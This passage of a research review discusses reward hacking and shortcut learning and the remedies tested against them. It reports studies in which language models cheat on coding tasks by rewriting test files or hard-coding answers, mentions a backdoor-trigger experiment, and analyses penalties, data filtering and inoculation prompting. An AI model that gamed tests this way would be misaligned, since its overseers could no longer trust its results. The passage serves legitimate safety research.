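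Greater capability could also help. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally flew better, passed more checkpoints and so raised the game score, the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the cost to a poorer patient, but a designer who cared only about health would have called it progress. Since the researchers chose both rewards in each pair, five out of nine is not an estimate of how often greater capability worsens results under a flawed reward.

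### Cheating across model generations

Recent measurements are mostly of task gaming, specifically language models cheating on programming tasks during evaluations. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard problems, with test files the agents could read and edit. A version updated in May 2026 compares ten models, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and finds no significant trend in cheating by release date. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, however, the newer and more capable ones cheated less. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which ran eight models on twenty tasks, also concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones.

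A falling rate on a fixed set of problems can hide a growing tendency to cheat. Suppose a model solves a share $q$ of the problems honestly and cheats on a share $e$ of the rest. Its overall cheating rate is

$$(1-q)\,e$$

If $q$ rises from 40% to 90% and $e$ from 5% to 20%, the overall cheating rate falls from 3% to 2%, even though the model is now four times as likely to cheat when it is stuck. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a similar effect, in which cheating shifts to harder tasks as models improve.

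In their own data, hard-coding depended heavily on whether honest work could succeed. Nine of the problems had faulty tests that rejected some valid solutions. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers on four of these nine but on only one of the other 145. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. In *Coding or Cheating?*, more of the models likewise tended to cheat on tasks at the edge of what they could solve.

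Impossible tasks remove this complication by setting $q$ to zero. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 attempts at impossible coding tasks, although it had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about 200 written dilemmas. The models in that study fell into two distinct groups, so not every recent model cheats at a high rate. Developers also change how they train models between generations, sometimes to discourage cheating, so comparing models by release date does not isolate the effect of capability.

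*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with mixed results on model size. The researchers trained models to combine given numbers into a target number. The reward depended on a test file that the model could rewrite, and the researchers checked the arithmetic separately. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

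The team then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80–90%, while the smaller Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20%. But Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, so model family mattered as well as size.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour from across machine learning and argues that large pretrained models can "supercharge" the old failures. The anecdotes are good evidence that such failures persist in capable systems, but they include no rates, so they can't establish a trend.

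### Larger models and dataset shortcuts

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) fine-tuned language models on texts containing shortcuts and found large models more robust than small ones, though not immune. Among the large models, the benefit of greater capability was less clear. Llama 2 13B did worse than Llama 2 7B on Yelp reviews with a shortcut in the writing style, and Llama 3 8B, which had more and better pretraining data, was not clearly more resistant than Llama 2 7B. The study suggests that a better model may also be better at picking up subtle cues.

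Extra size can even make a network rely more on shortcuts. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, networks with far more parameters than they need may memorise the training examples that lack the shortcut instead of learning the relevant features. In the X-ray example, such a network could follow the mark on 950 scans and memorise the other 50. It would make no training errors but still fail at a clinic where the mark is unrelated to the diagnosis.

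*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found this pattern in image classifiers, which often classified every training picture in the minority groups correctly but did consistently badly on new pictures from those groups. Hermann and colleagues also found that deeper networks relied more on an available cue. Greater capability therefore brings the expected benefit only if a network uses its extra capacity to learn the target, and pretraining on a wide range of text may make that easier.

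The trends seem to differ. Larger agents exploited several fixed, flawed rewards more, while larger language models resisted shortcuts better than smaller ones. But both trends have exceptions, and the measures are not comparable. Pan's team measured the loss of true reward, the programming studies count how often models cheat, and studies of shortcuts measure accuracy on data where the cue misleads. A fair comparison would use one family of models and the same cue, planted in correctly labelled data in one experiment and in a reward in another, and measure how reliance on the cue changes with model size.

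### Giving the rare cases more weight

Remedies are a better test than capability because each acts on a particular step. Balancing a dataset, or training for the worst-performing group, changes how much each situation counts. If $w(x)$ is the weight of situation $x$ and $s(x,y)$ the score for output $y$ in that situation, training looks for a rule $f$ that makes

$$\sum_x w(x)\,s\big(x,f(x)\big)$$

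as large as possible. A system that could choose its output separately in every situation would pick whichever output scored highest there, and the weights would make no difference. Weights matter when one rule has to serve many situations, as a rule based on the hospital's mark does.

Suppose we give each of the 50 scans with a misleading mark a weight of 19, so that together they count as much as the other 950. The rule that uses the mark then has a weighted accuracy of 50%, while the network that uses the lungs stays at 90%. Training for the worst group also favours the network that uses the lungs. The same mechanism produced the improvement that Zech's team saw when they equalised disease rates between hospitals. However, because 50 scans carry half the weight, the set is only about as informative as 190 equally weighted scans (the effective sample size, usually calculated as the squared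 sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares).

These methods usually need group labels to identify the correlation that the model should avoid. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't need them. It looks for attributes that a trained model relies on without justification, then retrains the model so that relying on them produces a high loss.

Balancing can also fail on shortcuts when a network memorises every training scan. In terms of the formula, such a network is close to choosing its output separately in each situation. Its training error is already near zero even in the worst group, so adding weight to that group changes little. This was true of the classifiers in the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Choosing among trained models by their average accuracy on held-out data made the problem worse, because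 the held-out data contained the same correlation.

Balancing the data would not have stopped the Lego agent's flip from earning reward. It can help with an exploit when the evaluator is a trained network with a shortcut, because it repairs the data used to train the evaluator. Singhal and colleagues tried this by balancing their comparisons for length.

A different change to the data did prevent an exploit. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the 1.2% of examples that showed cheating before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B almost never cheated, even though the test file would still have rewarded cheating. It reached a true reward of about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried. This remedy makes the model less likely to discover the exploit, and discovery matters little for a classifier.

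*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also suggests that the first discovery matters a lot. Language models playing a series of games often needed several games to find a planted exploit, but after using it once they almost always used it again. The models kept their earlier games in memory and weren't trained between them, so this is an analogy to training, not a measurement of it. Filtering should protect a model only until it finds the exploit by itself, and two of the eight models did so without any examples.

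### More varied training

Varying the training situations separates a cue from the correct label, as random coin positions did in CoinRun. The benefit can extend to cues that were not in the training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on examples with misleading correlations. The more of these the models trained on, the better they did on types of correlation they had never seen. Their accuracy on ordinary examples fell, and the paper suggests they may have relied on shortcuts to do well there.

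Varying the training tasks can discourage an exploit only if the evaluator's mistakes vary too. An evaluator that always rewards length will teach padding on a hundred kinds of prompt as readily as on one. Suppose instead that an exploit earns 1 point in the 10% of training environments that have a certain bug and nothing in the rest, while honest work earns 0.6 on average in both. A policy that can't tell the environments apart earns more by working honestly, since always trying the exploit would average only 0.1. A policy that can recognise the bug earns the most by exploiting it where it exists and working honestly elsewhere, for an average of 0.64. Variety therefore removes the incentive to exploit the bug only for the less capable policy.

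Cheating can also carry over to new tasks in a different form. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-7B learned during training to cheat by overwriting the test file. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, it then cheated by copying expected answers into its code. It did this in 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 3% before any of the training. A wider range of tasks with similarly weak tests would give a model more opportunities to practise cheating.

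### Correcting the score

Lowering the score for an exploit acts directly on its cause. When a model learns a shortcut from correct labels, there is no comparable error to fix, but designers can score something new, as Yang and colleagues did when they penalised needless tool calls.

Khalifa's team tried a penalty $p$ for cheating. An honest solution earned 1, a successful cheat $1-p$, and a failure 0. If cheating always passes the test and the model solves a share $q$ of the problems honestly, honest work pays better on average when

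$$q>1-p$$

With a penalty of 0.75, solving problems honestly earns more reward than cheating once the model can solve a quarter of them, compared with three quarters for a penalty of 0.25. Larger penalties did work better, and all of them brought cheating below 20% while the model's true reward kept improving during training. On HumanEval, the cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased. Applying the penalty didn't require knowing the right answers, because all cheating in this task involved changing a file, which a simple comparison could detect. Wu and Tang's penalty on an internal "shortcut" score also lowers the reward for suspected cheating, but it relies on a less certain detector.

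Low cheating rates alone do not show that a remedy has worked. When the researchers instead told the model in its prompt not to modify the tests, cheating fell even faster, but the stricter wording drove the true reward to zero and the milder one left it near 40%. (BaitBench's warning to its agents barely reduced cheating in the first place.)

Adding more tests may not fix an evaluator either. In EvilGenie, three of Claude Code's solutions used a heuristic that didn't solve the problem in general but passed both the visible and the held-out tests. Both sets of tests came from the same collection, which had too little variety, so the held-out tests had the same gaps as the visible ones.

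*IR³* (2026) proposes to correct learned rewards by estimating which part comes from legitimate features and which from hacked ones, then removing the hacked part. One version automatically adjusts a penalty on hacking until hacking is below a chosen limit. Because that limit applies to the *estimated* hacking, it does not protect against an exploit that the method has counted as legitimate.

### Staying close to a reference model

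*IR³* also penalises the new policy for moving away from the original one, as most reinforcement learning from human feedback does. Under the formula given earlier for the best penalised policy, an answer that scores one point more than the alternatives has its odds multiplied by $e^{\beta}$, where a lower $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. If the original policy produces such an exploit once in 10,000 answers, the new policy produces it 69% of the time with $\beta=10$ but only 1.5% with $\beta=5$. The stronger penalty hardly helps against padding that was already in 10% of the original answers, since the new policy would still pad 94% of the time.

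We should therefore expect a closeness penalty to work against exploits that are unlikely under the reference model. It should help with a shortcut only if the reference model doesn't already use the cue, and a classifier trained from random weights has no useful reference to stay close to. Starting from a good solution does not by itself prevent a shortcut. Wu and colleagues found that a network that had already learned from ordinary pictures switched to using their planted pixel.

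Pan and colleagues provide an indirect test of whether distance from a trusted policy reveals an exploit. They compared the actions of a small, trusted agent with those of other agents, and used the average distance to identify the ones with low true reward. This detector's AUC ranged from 45% to 89% across five tasks (chance is 50%). It did worst in the COVID simulation, where the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. Another detector, based on how much the distance varied over time, reached 88% there. An agent can apparently do harm with actions that look ordinary on average but come at unusual times. Each task had only 10 to 23 agents, and they had trained without a penalty for moving away from the trusted policy, so these figures don't measure how well such a penalty would have worked.

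### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Most remedies so far have helped one failure more than the other. Inoculation prompting, which two groups introduced in October 2025, appears to help both. Developers ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then remove that instruction when they use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in four settings, which divide as follows under the regrading test.

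| Training examples | Would a judge mark them down? | Effect of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ratings of restaurant reviews, always high if the review mentioned ambience | No: shortcut | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Maths questions in which the user's proposed answer was always right | No: shortcut | Most prompts saying the user was right reduced agreement with wrong answers |
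| Programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test | Yes: copied exploit | More correct programs and less hard-coding |
| Persuasive but hostile replies from Reddit | Yes: bad examples | Four of five prompts reduced hostility |

In the restaurant setting, the model learned from reviews labelled with the topics they mentioned, and the test reversed the link between ambience and ratings. Instructions that stated the link precisely worked better than vague ones, and instructions about an unrelated topic worked much worse. In the maths setting, small changes in wording had large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions asking for praise made the model praise users less but mostly did not reduce how often it accepted their mistakes.

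In the programming setting, the base model Qwen 2 7B trained only on hard-coded solutions. Even so, with two of the four inoculation prompts, it wrote correct programs more often after training than before. The hard-coded solutions count as exploits because a judge would mark them down, but the model copied them and never had to discover that they earned reward. Wichers and colleagues used only this kind of imitation and left reinforcement learning to later work.

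In *Countdown-Code*, the reward itself reinforced the exploit. Telling the model to use the loophole during reinforcement learning nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was removed. But the true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered, so penalties and filtered data gave better results. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* reports that Anthropic found general instructions effective when a model trained on its own outputs, whereas training by imitation needed instructions that described the specific misbehaviour. This may be because a model training on its own outputs cheats with the instruction in view, so the instruction fits whatever form the cheating takes.

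Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, mostly studied how far bad behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the instruction, the models were much less prone to broad misbehaviour than models trained normally, but they still hacked. The result is therefore evidence about limiting the consequences of exploits rather than preventing them.

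They also trained a model to write insecure code whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" greatly weakened the trigger's effect. The trigger is a cue, as in a shortcut, but a judge would also mark down the insecure code, so this setting doesn't fit either category neatly.

### What a shared remedy proves

Inoculation has reduced both shortcuts, such as relying on ambience, and exploits, such as hard-coding a test. This does not show that the two have the same cause, because inoculation also works on harmless, unrelated behaviour such as speaking Spanish. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

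The two share a later step, in which behaviour learned from training examples spreads to other prompts. Tan's team suggests that the inoculation instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so the model is under less pressure to change in general. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly describes inoculation as cutting the link between flawed training rewards and behaviour in deployment. In comments on the post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project explains more specifically that the instruction prompts the model to behave *worse* than the training examples, so training doesn't strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

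Some of the evidence supports these explanations. In Wichers's experiments, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculation, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But inoculation also worked on Qwen 2, even though none of the instructions made it hard-code answers before training.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, offer a simpler explanation for part of the effect. If every training prompt contains the same sentence, a model can learn to show the behaviour only when that sentence is present, and removing the sentence is then a distribution shift. On this account, inoculation works partly by giving the model a new dataset shortcut.

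To test this, they repeated several published experiments with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus. Some of these sentences also suppressed the trained behaviour, though in the Spanish experiment they did the opposite. They also rephrased the inoculation instruction in thousands of ways, so that no fixed sentence could serve as a cue. The rephrasing often brought back both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour. When the models were trained on examples of reward hacking, it removed most of the protection against broader misbehaviour. They conclude that the size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. Their experiments used weaker models and only one training run per data point.

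If inoculation works on both failures, that is only weak evidence that they have the same cause, because inoculation works on so many things. Suppose it had a 90% chance of working on both if they had the same cause and an 80% chance if they had different ones. Someone who began with even odds should then raise the probability of a common cause only from 50% to about 53%. Success with a remedy that acts on one early step would be stronger evidence, because it would be unlikely to help a failure that doesn't involve that step.

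By that standard, the more specific remedies are evidence against a common origin for the two failures. Of the two examples, rebalancing the data helps only with the hospital's mark, and correcting the score helps only with the flipped brick. Both kinds of repair can help with padding learned through a reward model, because it involves both failures.

A remedy that fails is weaker evidence than one that works, since someone may have applied it badly or too weakly. For a closer comparison, researchers could train one model on the restaurant reviews and on hard-coded programs, using thousands of rephrasings of each inoculation instruction. If the instructions still protected against one failure but not the other, the two would differ even in the later step that they now seem to share.
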